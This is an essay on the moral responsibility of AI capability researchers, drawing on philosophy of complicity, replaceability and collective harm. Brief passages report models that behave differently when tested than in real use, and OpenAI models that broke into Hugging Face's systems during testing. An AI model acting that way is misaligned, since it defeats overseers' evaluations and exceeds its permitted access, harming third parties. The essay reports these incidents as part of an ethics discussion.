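# What individual AI researchers are responsible for when they make AI more capable

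## What capability work is, and when a person answers for its effects

Capability work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. Much of it happens at frontier AI companies, also called labs, which train the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some researchers who do this work believe the systems they help build could cause a catastrophe, or even kill everyone. None of them alone decides what their company builds, and none controls what customers, criminals, governments or the systems themselves do later. Such a researcher might ask how much responsibility they bear if they improve a training method, their employer uses it, and something terrible follows that they neither chose nor could have stopped.

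Capability work takes several forms. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model acquires most of its general abilities from data. Pretraining researchers look for better data, better network designs and better ways to use a fixed amount of computing. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks such as programming, and according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, developers increasingly look to this stage for gains. Other engineers get more training out of the same chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes development as a set of overlapping stages, from collecting data to monitoring after release, which different developers sometimes carry out. Pretraining research is about as clear a case of capability work as there is, but in borderline cases it is a judgement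 call whether a job's main effect is to make AI more capable. An engineer who keeps a computing cluster running supports both safety experiments and giant training runs, and someone who builds the lab's website brings in money for the next model.

### From an experiment to a possible catastrophe

Suppose a researcher has an idea about how a model learns from its data, and a small experiment shows that her method reaches the same performance with a fifth less computing. She has more say over the method now than she will later. She probably chose the idea, or at least the team that works on such ideas. She can drop it, or argue that someone should study its dangers before anyone scales it up. Her manager decides whether she gets the computing for a larger test.

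Company leaders decide how large a training run to start, when to start it and which improvements to include. Her improvement is one of many, and the company may well use the saving to build a more capable model instead of a cheaper one. She can still voice a worry or ask to move to other work. Taking the method back is harder, because her colleagues already know it and some will change employers. Labs treat such knowledge as hazardous. In November 2026 the evaluation nonprofit METR reported on how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing the causes risked giving others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A researcher's influence therefore includes what she publishes or tells friends at other labs.

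Staff then test the model for dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which a developer names in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. The developer then ties test results to decisions about development and release. The company therefore sets its own thresholds, and its leaders decide what to do when a model comes near one. The researcher can tell the testers what her method has probably changed, which they may have no other way of knowing. But some models can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Models can also cause harm before release. In July 2026, during OpenAI's own security testing, its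 models, one of them unreleased, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Executives decide whether to release an AI system, and strangers then decide how to use it. AAP notes that criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and that underground sellers package it for less skilled buyers. If misuse leads to catastrophe, someone outside the lab chooses the target. In a loss of control, no one chooses it, because the AI system pursues something its makers did not intend and they fail to stop it. By then the researcher can warn people, help with defences or resign, but so can any other well-informed insider.

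A researcher has the most influence when she knows least about where her work will lead. This makes blame hard to assign, because blame depends on both influence and knowledge.

### Cause, blame and duty

"Responsible" can mean three things here, and people often confuse them. It can mean that a person's act was among the causes of an outcome, that she deserves blame or praise for what she did, or that she has a duty to do something from now on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates cause from blame with the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused it, but we may doubt that she is to blame. Duty is distinct from both. A researcher whose old method turns up in a dangerous system may deserve no blame for inventing the method and still have a duty to help contain the system, if she is one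 of the few people who understand it.

Philosophers usually hold that blame requires both control and knowledge. A researcher has a good deal of control over her own work, since no one forces her to do it and people with her skills can generally find another job. She has almost no control over the final outcome. So it's much easier to hold her responsible for contributing to a catastrophe than for the catastrophe itself, and anyone who blames her needs to make clear which of the two they mean.

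The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may need to be aware of to be responsible for an action: what she is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives open to her. In its running example, John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she breaks her arm. Philosophers disagree about how precisely John must have foreseen the injury to be responsible for it. Some say he must have believed that this kind of injury could follow, while others say it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt.

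The pretraining researcher's responsibility depends almost entirely on how that dispute is resolved. She can easily foresee that more capable models will help some attackers, but not that her method will contribute to a particular attack on a particular power grid. Some of her colleagues say openly that they fear far worse. The usual standard is reasonable foreseeability, which covers what a person could have been expected to foresee, whether or not she did. By that standard, a researcher in 2026 is expected to foresee much more than one in 2017 was.

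A researcher may also not know the effects of her work because she hasn't looked into them. If John thought the button was a light switch because he ignored a warning sign above it, most philosophers would say that his ignorance does not fully excuse him. Some, including Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, reply that John is to blame for his ignorance only if he knew it was wrong to ignore the sign. If he didn't, we have to look for an earlier act that he knew was wrong, and there may not be one. One objection to views that require conscious awareness is that people could avoid blame just by not thinking about what they do. This objection seems especially strong inside a lab, where a researcher may only have to go to the next floor to ask the people who run the danger tests.

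### Contributing to someone else's wrong

If a researcher is guilty of something when someone else uses AI she made more capable to attack a power grid, the natural word for it is complicity. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a précis of their book, Chiara Lepora of Médecins Sans Frontières and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity narrowly as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. On their account, people who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a principal and bears full responsibility along with the others. People whose involvement has no causal effect, such as those who pardon a wrong wholly in the past, are less than complicit. Other philosophers base complicity on the intention to take part, whether or not the contribution makes a difference.

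Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity comes in degrees. *What is complicity?*, a summary of their conditions, rules it out if a person did not know she was contributing, did not know the thing was wrong, or contributed nothing. Otherwise, blame depends on how voluntary her contribution was, how essential it was, and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. The pretraining researcher's contribution is highly voluntary but usually not very essential. Shared purpose is harder to judge, because she shares the company's aim of building a stronger model, but no one at the company aims at disaster.

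The definition also requires a wrong for her to be complicit in. In a case of misuse, the attack is plainly a wrong, and the company's carelessness in releasing the model may be another. In a loss of control, the only possible wrong is the company's decision to run the risk. She contributed to a wrong if that decision was reckless, but only to an accident if it was reasonable. A research lead who helped make a reckless decision looks more like a principal than an accomplice. Even contributing to a wrong might be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good, as Lepora and Goodin (2013) allow in *On Complicity and Compromise*.

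### The problem of many hands

At each step from experiment to catastrophe, the person who acts can point to somebody else. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Because so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. People commonly respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole, but Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. He writes in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that if only the organisation is held responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did.

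Thompson himself still judges individuals, but examines their excuses more closely. One excuse is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is often true in a large organisation. But if it excuses one researcher, it also excuses every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. Thompson therefore adjusts the usual test of causation, on which an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. He holds that an act also counts as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other act sufficient for the outcome. If two labs discover the same decisive method in the same month, and either discovery would have been enough, neither was strictly necessary, but both count on the adjusted test. The adjustment works less well for a thousand small improvements, any nine hundred of which would have been enough,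 because no single improvement is sufficient. It also determines only who counts as a cause, not whether a replaceable researcher should take the job.

For small contributions, it is more useful to describe the outcome more exactly. Thompson observes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that no one person caused "the environmental harm" of the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Likewise, perhaps nobody in a lab is responsible for "the catastrophe", but four or five identifiable people are responsible for leaving a known fault out of their team's report. To be responsible, Thompson argues, an executive need not have foreseen the exact mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when everyone has strong incentives to finish fast. People who say they had no choice usually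 had choices they disliked, and they are still responsible for the one they made.

Thompson concedes that the sum of each person's fair share of blame can still fall short of the harm. He proposes giving particular people the job of watching for faults in how the organisation works and getting them fixed, so that everyone knows who failed if the faults remain. He notes that people who know of a fault often lack the power to fix it, while those with the power don't know about it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) provides an example. It traces the models' conduct partly to OpenAI's own training, and acknowledges that a team saw signs of it in May and that the leaders who handled a security response in early July did not recognise their significance. Overseers need both inside knowledge and independence, which are hard to combine. For example, a lab employee who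 receives much of her pay in company shares or share options has inside knowledge but isn't independent.

Thompson was writing about officials, whose office gives them some authority. Most researchers have no such authority, so only a more modest responsibility carries over to them. A researcher who notices a fault can make sure that someone with authority hears of it, and can ask who is in charge of fixing it. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees defend individual responsibility more strongly in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), calling it "too quick" to conclude that joint action leaves, in principle, a shortfall in what individuals answer for.

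### Four views of the facts

Whether a researcher contributes to anything bad depends on what AI will do, and people disagree about that. Some think capability work does great good on balance, through faster science and better medicine, and that the risks are worth taking. Some regard AI as a powerful but ordinary technology that will spread only as fast as institutions adapt to it, and that societies can regulate much as they regulated electricity or cars. Others think AI is dangerous but that it is better for careful people to build it than careless ones. Sam Bowman of Anthropic wrote in *The Checklist* (2024) that the company's safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology. Still others think AI is too dangerous to build now. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, suggested that preventing a global race could require "a temporary ban on improving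 model capabilities", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Two months earlier, more than 1,100 staff at top AI firms had asked the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a milder request that people with different views of AI could sign.

The moral question a researcher faces depends on which premise about AI is true. If the work does great good, she has to ask what harm she would be responsible for if she stopped, since delaying a cure also harms people. If AI is an ordinary technology, she has any good engineer's duties to test honestly, document faults, and take foreseeable misuse seriously. Extinction is then no longer a concern, and neither is most of her alleged complicity. If AI is dangerous but safer when careful people build it, she needs to know whether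 her employer really is careful, and whether her method helps it stay ahead or just makes every lab faster. If nobody should be building these systems now, her company is doing wrong and she is knowingly helping, so the only remaining question is whether something justifies her help.

These premises are partly moral. Two people can agree that the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent and disagree about whether a company may impose that chance on billions of people who never accepted it. People can also hold a mix of views. Andy Matuschak, an independent designer of software for reading and learning, wrote in *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?* (2023) that he wanted to see artificial general intelligence in his lifetime, only more slowly or more carefully. In *Ethics of AI-based invention* (2023), he wrote that he would not be comfortable doing capability work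 himself, and he worried about even building reading tools on other people's models. An acquaintance told him that he was "just not that important". Matuschak thought this was basically right about his direct effect, but it left out the imitators and investors his work might attract.

A lab is also a difficult place to form a view on how dangerous AI is. One contributor to *Anonymous advice*, a collection of expert views published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had noticed that people at capability labs tend to have or develop the view that making AI safe will be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to motivated reasoning and social pressure. That is one person's impression, and optimists may be more likely to take such jobs. But if the contributor is even partly right, a researcher who has become less worried about the danger since she was hired should check whether the evidence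 changed or only her surroundings did.

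## George the chemist: would someone else do the work anyway?

A researcher who believes her work is dangerous may still see no point in refusing to do it, because the lab would hire someone else. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, has offered this excuse for his own career, and labs make a similar argument when they say that others will build the technology if they don't. Philosophers have debated the excuse since the 1970s, often using the example of an unemployed chemist called George.

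George comes from *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, and Bernard Williams attacks it. George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, which rules out some jobs. His wife has to work to support the family, and their small children are suffering as a result. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on if George refuses. The post will go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster than George would. The older chemist is making the offer partly because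 this rival's zeal alarms him.

A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, and would think the answer obvious, since his family gains and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams thinks the answer is wrong. He objects just as much to the reasoning, which excludes the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If George knows that things will go worse when he refuses, the utilitarian holds him responsible for the worse result. Williams calls this negative responsibility, and he complains that it treats the rival as merely part of a causal chain that starts with George. The rival has aims of his own, and George's refusal lets him take the job but doesn't make him do anything. And if George must take the job because of what the rival would otherwise do, then the rival's aims determine what George does with his life.

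Williams uses "integrity" to mean something like acting from the convictions one has built one's life around. The utilitarian counts George's opposition to these weapons, but only as one source of satisfaction among many, which George should set aside when others outweigh it. Williams thinks it absurd to demand this of anyone with a deep enough conviction, because it cuts them off from their own reasons for acting.

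Williams does not claim that people may always refuse to take part in harm. In a companion case, a captain in a South American town is about to have twenty captives shot. He offers a visiting botanist, Jim, the privilege of shooting one of them, and will free the rest if Jim does. Williams thinks Jim probably should shoot. Nor does he argue that George's misery from guilt would outweigh the benefits of taking the job. On utilitarian premises such guilt would be irrational, and one man's feelings would count for little anyway. Williams admits that his points about integrity do not by themselves settle practical dilemmas, and he has no rule that separates George from Jim. He thinks it may matter that Jim's captives are real people standing in front of him, while other possible victims are hypothetical, in the future or somewhere else.

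The possible victims of an AI researcher's work are like George's in that respect, except that there could be eight billion of them. Williams gives her no way to weigh that number. His argument also depends on what she already believes. The rival chemist may have as much integrity as George if he sincerely thinks his country needs the weapons. So integrity can give a researcher a reason to refuse work she objects to, but she can't use it to judge whether her objection is a good one, and it gives a colleague who has no objection no reason to refuse.

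### MacAskill's case for taking the job

The philosopher William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gave the older chemist's argument its most careful defence. He discusses earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the pay. He asks which careers do the most good for others, not what anyone has a duty to do or who deserves blame.

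He starts with Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she hadn't taken the post, the charity would have hired someone slightly less efficient who saved nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week. If she instead took a lucrative job and gave most of the money away, nearly all the good her donations did would be additional, because hardly anyone in her place would have donated it.

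The harm a person does by taking a job shrinks in the same way. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. Someone else would have taken the job, and there is no reason to think she will cause more carbon dioxide emissions than that person would have. Carbon dioxide harms everyone a little, wherever it comes from, so only the total matters. If she leaves the total unchanged, she makes nobody worse off, and the people who receive her donations are better off. MacAskill thinks the world's poorest people, if they understood this, would ask her to take the job.

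One case where he discounts the harm in a job is when the worker harms the same people her replacement would, and no more than the replacement would. Often, though, they would harm different people. A trader who speculates on wheat may hurt some poor families whom her replacement would have spared. In such cases, he requires that the harm be a side effect she foresees but doesn't intend. She must also either do less harm than her replacement would or do much more good with her donations than harm with her trades. He accepts that doing slightly more good than harm isn't enough. Few people think it right to bomb a factory, knowing that 100 civilians will die, to save 101 others.

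The risk of an AI catastrophe is more like carbon dioxide than like wheat, because everyone faces the same risk. On MacAskill's reasoning, then, whether a researcher's work is defensible depends almost entirely on whether she raises the total risk. An average researcher may not, if the next candidate would work just as fast. A brilliant researcher does raise it, so her donations would have to do far more good than the added risk does harm. For example, adding a one-in-a-million chance that eight billion people die amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which would be hard to make up for by donating from a salary. A researcher who keeps her salary can't use this defence unless she makes the work safer or slower than her replacement would.

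MacAskill gives two historical examples to show that good people take such jobs. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Friedrich Engels hated his work at a capitalist family firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. MacAskill thinks that anyone who rejects his conclusion has to explain why we admire the two men.

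These examples are less helpful for AI than they look. Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have. A pretraining researcher who copied him would be secretly doing bad work for an employer who trusted her, and her colleagues would probably notice. Engels is closer to a researcher who gives her pay to safety groups. But adding one first-rate researcher may strengthen a model quite a lot, while Engels did very little to strengthen capitalism by being one more manager in a textile firm.

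The example of Engels is more useful as a reply to Williams. MacAskill grants that George has a strong reason to refuse, but thinks most graduates are not like George. Many, he says, have no deep commitments against the careers open to them, and others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. For example, a climate campaigner might refuse to work for an oil company even though her salary there could pay for more climate work than she could ever do herself. If her concern is the climate, MacAskill says, integrity requires her to revise her commitment.

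Whether this argument works depends on what George is committed to. If he wants there to be fewer of these weapons, taking the job serves his purpose, since he would make them more slowly than his rival. Williams gives this reading some support by listing the abolition of chemical and biological warfare as an example of a project a person might have. But George may instead be committed to not making such weapons himself. In that case he has made no mistake about the facts, and his rival's zeal is irrelevant. AI researchers differ in the same way. A researcher who wants the world to get through the arrival of powerful AI safely has to care about who would replace her, while one who refuses to help build something that might kill everyone does not.

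MacAskill doesn't defend what he calls reprehensible careers, such as contract killing, guarding a concentration camp or trafficking children, because the moral reasons against them are much stronger and a decent person could hardly bring herself to do them. He also concedes that people who take jobs they hate may burn out, and that well-paid colleagues may corrupt them into staying in the job and keeping the money. His remedies include joining a community of like-minded people, declaring one's intentions in public, and trying the job for a year or two to find out how serious the danger is. A banker can try the job with little harm, but in capability work the trial itself does some of the harm, because a researcher's improvements stay behind when she leaves.

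### The arithmetic

Sophie's sum assumes that the charity is certain to fill her post and that the runner-up would otherwise do nothing of importance. Without those assumptions, it becomes:

difference made = a − p × b + p × c

Here *a* is the effect of the person who takes the post, *p* is the probability that the employer would otherwise have filled it, and *b* is the effect the replacement would have had in the post. The last term covers the displaced person, who does something else with effect *c*. For Sophie, *a* is 10, *p* is 1, *b* is 9 and *c* is 0, which gives one life a week.

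Suppose a pretraining researcher would add 10 units a year to AI capabilities (all numbers here are invented). If she declines the job, the lab has a 90 per cent chance of filling it with someone who would add 8. How much her choice changes overall progress depends heavily on where that person would work if she took the job.

| What the runner-up does instead | *c* | Difference made |
|---|---|---|
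| Leaves AI | 0 | 10 − 7.2 + 0 = 2.8 |
| Does capability work at another lab | 7 | 10 − 7.2 + 6.3 = 9.1 |
| Does safety work that offsets 4 units | −4 | 10 − 7.2 − 3.6 = −0.8 |

The researcher is equally replaceable in all three rows. Yet if the runner-up goes to another lab, she speeds up the field almost as much as if nobody could have replaced her. George, by contrast, reduces the amount of weapons research by 4 units if he takes the post and does 6 units where his rival would have done 10. A full comparison would also subtract whatever the researcher would otherwise have done with her time, such as safety research she gave up to take the job.

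The trouble with *c* is that the runner-up probably displaces someone at the other lab, who displaces someone else in turn. Economists avoid following this chain by asking how many people the whole market employs after one more person enters it. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* sets out the standard answer. A new applicant pushes pay down very slightly. At the lower pay, employers hire a few more people and a few existing workers leave for other fields, and between them these two changes make room for the newcomer. The share of the room that comes from new hiring is the number of jobs she adds:

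extra workers = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

The demand elasticity is how strongly employers' hiring responds to pay, and the supply elasticity is how strongly workers' willingness to do the job responds to it. If a 1 per cent fall in pay leads employers to hire 1 per cent more people and 1 per cent of workers to leave, each newcomer adds half a job. The number of jobs a newcomer adds is always between zero and one. It is close to zero where a licensing body caps the number of places, as with training posts for British barristers, and close to one in highly specialised work, where employers can't find enough people.

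Suppose, again for illustration, that engineers with general skills can easily move to other industries, so their supply elasticity is 4, while the demand elasticity is 1. One more engineer adds 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.2, of a job. For experienced pretraining researchers, the supply elasticity might be 0.5, because few people can do the work at any salary, and the demand elasticity 2. One more researcher adds 2 ÷ (0.5 + 2), or 0.8, of a job. If each does 10 units of work a year, the engineer adds 2 units and the researcher adds 8.

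The model treats workers as equally skilled, so it leaves out the difference in skill between the person a lab hires and the runner-up. It also measures the number of researchers rather than the progress they make. If a lab is short of chips, a new researcher may partly take computing time away from her colleagues, and the field speeds up by less than you would expect from the headcount.

### Why 80,000 Hours changed its mind

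MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, which did much to spread the replaceability argument. In 2015 it apologised for how it had done so, admitting in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* that it had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple version and had used it in partial defence of harmful jobs. The argument shows only that a person's true effect is smaller than it appears. Half of a large harm is still large, but people had been treating the smaller effect as close to zero.

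The post gives three reasons to think the true effect is often substantial. Employers sometimes can't find anyone else at the same salary, so *p* may be well below 1. The person who gets the offer is usually the best candidate, and often much better than the next, so *b* may be well below *a*. And the displaced person goes to work somewhere else, so *c* is rarely zero.

All three seem to apply with particular force at a frontier lab. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024) considers the argument that so many people apply to AI companies that one more harmful hire makes no difference, and concludes that it "isn't that strong". High salaries and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent. An offer is also evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the next applicant. If the work is harmful, being better at it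 means doing more harm, so she can't claim that she hardly matters.

It is hard to establish how short of talent the labs are. Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, noted that some firms, including the trading firm Jane Street, hire everyone who is good enough rather than filling a fixed number of posts. Anyone who turns such a firm down leaves it one person short. Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that firms gradually raise their standard as more able people enter a field, so in the long run the effect of one more entrant is closer to the supply-and-demand answer. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours put that answer at between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job in ordinary markets. With a range that wide, a researcher can't tell whether her refusal matters a little or a great deal, but she can rule out the claim that it doesn't matter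 at all.

80,000 Hours also gave a moral reason that would hold even if *p* were 1 and *b* equalled *a*. It is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them. Jim is probably right to shoot a man who was going to die anyway, but his shot saves nineteen people, while shooting ahead of the hitman saves nobody. Being replaceable weakens one reason against a harmful act, but the reason for doing it has to come from some other good. George has such reasons, because taking the job would slow the research down and feed his children. A researcher who believes her work is harmful, and whose only defence is that someone else would do it, hasn't yet given a reason to do it.

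### Glover on "it makes no difference"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) examines several such excuses, including the claim that a contribution is too small to count. In an example quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), bandits who each used to steal a whole plate of beans instead take one bean each from every plate. No bandit does anyone noticeable harm, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover counts each bean as a fraction of the harm. That answers a researcher who says her improvement is tiny, but not George's adviser, who says the whole harm will happen without George.

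Glover found George's kind of excuse very hard to dispute for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences, so he looked for consequences that people tend to overlook, such as the example a refusal sets. He argued that people who act independently weaken the social pressure on everyone else and make it easier to question powerful people and orthodox views. Williams had dismissed such effects in George's case because he thought George was too obscure to set a precedent and other people's minds were probably made up. Williams may have been right about a jobless chemist, but AI research is a small field whose members know one another and follow one another's moves. A well-known researcher who turns down a lab may influence several people who are still undecided, and a formula that compares her only with the runner-up leaves out that influence.

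Taking a job because someone else would take it may also be unfair. Glover distinguished between a person who stops helping to push a car, which leaves the others with more to push, and a person who doesn't vote, which burdens nobody. The lecture notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) include the objection that failing to do one's part can be unfair even if it burdens nobody. This objection is stronger for capability work. MacAskill observes that controversial jobs often pay more because fewer people are willing to do them. If some researchers turn down labs on principle, a researcher who accepts because "someone will" is paid more partly because others refused.

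According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover also discusses the danger that people will use the argument to rationalise terrible behaviour, and the possible remedy of keeping it among a few people who can be trusted with it. Something similar happened when 80,000 Hours taught the argument to young people choosing careers. It found that they were misusing the argument, and wrote that it might have been better not to draw attention to it. A researcher who finds the argument persuasive should remember that it appeals most to people who already want the job.

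### When the replacement is an AI agent

Until recently, "someone else" meant another person. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, can now do part of a researcher's job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. They were 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, 35 per cent for launching them, and 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

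Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that these figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and that OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks they choose. The figures therefore do not mean that agents can do 46 per cent of a researcher's job. A person still has to find and fix the agents' failures. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes.

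The older chemist's argument has nevertheless become stronger for someone whose job is mostly routine. If a researcher declines to monitor training runs, an agent can do most of the monitoring. The lab can run another copy of the agent without hiring anyone away from a rival, so this leaves no gap elsewhere, though each copy does use chips. In the labour-market formula, this is a large rise in the supply elasticity. If it rose from 0.5 to 8 in the illustration above, with the demand elasticity still at 2, an extra researcher would add 0.2 of a job instead of 0.8.

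Agents may instead increase the difference made by a researcher whose job is to have ideas, because she now directs a great deal of labour. Infobae reports that by October each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day. In the earlier example, the researcher would add 10 units, and the runner-up for her job would add 8 but would otherwise leave AI. If agents make both of them five times as productive, her difference rises from 2.8 units to 50 − 0.9 × 40, or 14. It would still be 10 if the lab were now certain to replace her. Her difference falls only if agents close the gap between her and the runner-up, for example by supplying the ideas themselves. If she would add 50 units and the runner-up 48, and the lab were certain to replace her, she would make a difference of just 2.

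The evidence on who supplies the ideas is recent and changing. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. Infobae reports that for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Post-training researchers still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their lead in generating ideas for much longer.

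In the September instalment of its reporting, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher and hopes to have one by March 2028. If it succeeds, a lab will lose very little when one researcher refuses to do the work, or even when a hundred do. A capability researcher who tells herself in 2026 that the lab could easily replace her is probably exaggerating, but each improvement she makes to the lab's agents makes her and her colleagues easier to replace.

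## The Dresden bomber crews: a small share in a large harm

Even if nobody would replace her, a researcher may think her work is too small a part of the whole to make a difference. The philosopher Christopher Kutz tests this excuse in *Complicity* (2000) with the case of the airmen who bombed the German city of Dresden in February 1945. If one crew had stayed home, no other would have replaced it, but so many others flew that the city would have burned just the same.

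Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* gives Kutz's figures. About 8,000 men flew in 1,000 planes, and many thousands more helped plan and support the raid. The bombs started a firestorm, people suffocated in their shelters, and some 35,000 civilians died. Had 999 planes flown, just as many would have died. A commission that the city set up in 2004 has since arrived at a lower death toll, concluding that the raids of 13 to 15 February killed up to 25,000 people, according to the City of Dresden's *Dresden historical commission publishes final report* (2015). The argument works with either figure.

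Kutz also treats the raid as wrong, which people dispute. Levine writes that it did nothing to bring victory closer. The historian Tami Davis Biddle notes in The Wilson Quarterly's *Sifting Dresden's Ashes* that Dresden contained military targets, and that the attack resembled others the British and Americans carried out that winter. An airman in a justified attack would bear far less blame, and so would a researcher at a company that is doing nothing wrong.

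### Answering for what people do together

Most people assume that they are responsible for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could control whether it happened. Kutz observes that, on these assumptions, no airman over Dresden was responsible. Nearly everyone on the ground would be cleared as well, which leaves nobody responsible for the deaths. He therefore proposes the Complicity Principle, under which anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is responsible for what the other participants do, and for the whole of what they do together, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, 2018).

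To take part, a person needs a participatory intention, an intention to do her own part in something a group does together. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, explains that her part is whatever task she ought to perform if the group is to reach its shared goal. The members' ideas of the goal must overlap, but they needn't know one another or respond to one another's actions. Kutz deliberately made the definition loose enough to cover employees who say they are only doing their jobs, and members of crime syndicates whose bosses keep them ignorant of one another's work.

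Kutz's everyday example is a picnic. One friend buys the wine and the other buys the cheese, but both can say "we had a picnic". Suppose one of them spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other is fetching drinks from the car. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, uses this case to show how mild accountability in Kutz's sense can be. The friend at the car did nothing wrong, but she may still owe the gardener an apology or a share of the cost of the damage.

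A person who is accountable in this sense owes some response, even if he isn't guilty. Levine would not accuse the Dresden crewmen of homicide. He thinks they owe regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with post-war Germany. He would think badly of an airman who said he didn't care what happened because he had no effect on the numbers. Kutz argues in *Complicitous Accountability* (2000), a chapter of the book, that every participant owes something, but that how much he owes depends on his position, including whether he did the harm directly.

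A researcher might deny that she has any such intention. She might say that she wants to understand how models learn, and that what the company does with her results is its own affair. Pauer-Studer describes two examples from Kutz of people who make this kind of excuse. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. He may have doubts about the company's aims, but Kutz counts him as complicit because he keeps working with it. Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, does research in a university laboratory on a technology that will probably go into weapons, and the US Defense Department funds the research. Miriam says she only works in the lab, and Kutz replies that what she does there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

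Pauer-Studer thinks this reply relies too much on psychology. Kutz suggests that Miriam can't believe her own excuse, but some people are very good at believing such excuses. Pauer-Studer asks instead whether a person's account of her job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the institution she does it for. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge. Whatever justice Morgen tried to do, he did it as an officer of the SS's own courts. Lawson changes Kutz's principle differently, replacing intentional participation with knowing participation. On his version, a researcher's love of science is no excuse once she knows what she is helping to do.

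The legal philosopher John Gardner argues in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that an accomplice always makes a causal contribution, but makes it through what the main wrongdoer does. Levine, replying to a critical review by Gardner, points out that Kutz also thinks people owe more when they cause harm directly. Gardner and Kutz may nearly agree about Dresden, since each plane's bombs probably killed someone, even if the fire would have reached the same cellar anyway. They disagree more clearly about a researcher whose experiments all fail. Kutz would count her as a participant because she did her part in building the model, but Gardner would not consider her complicit if nothing she did affected the model.

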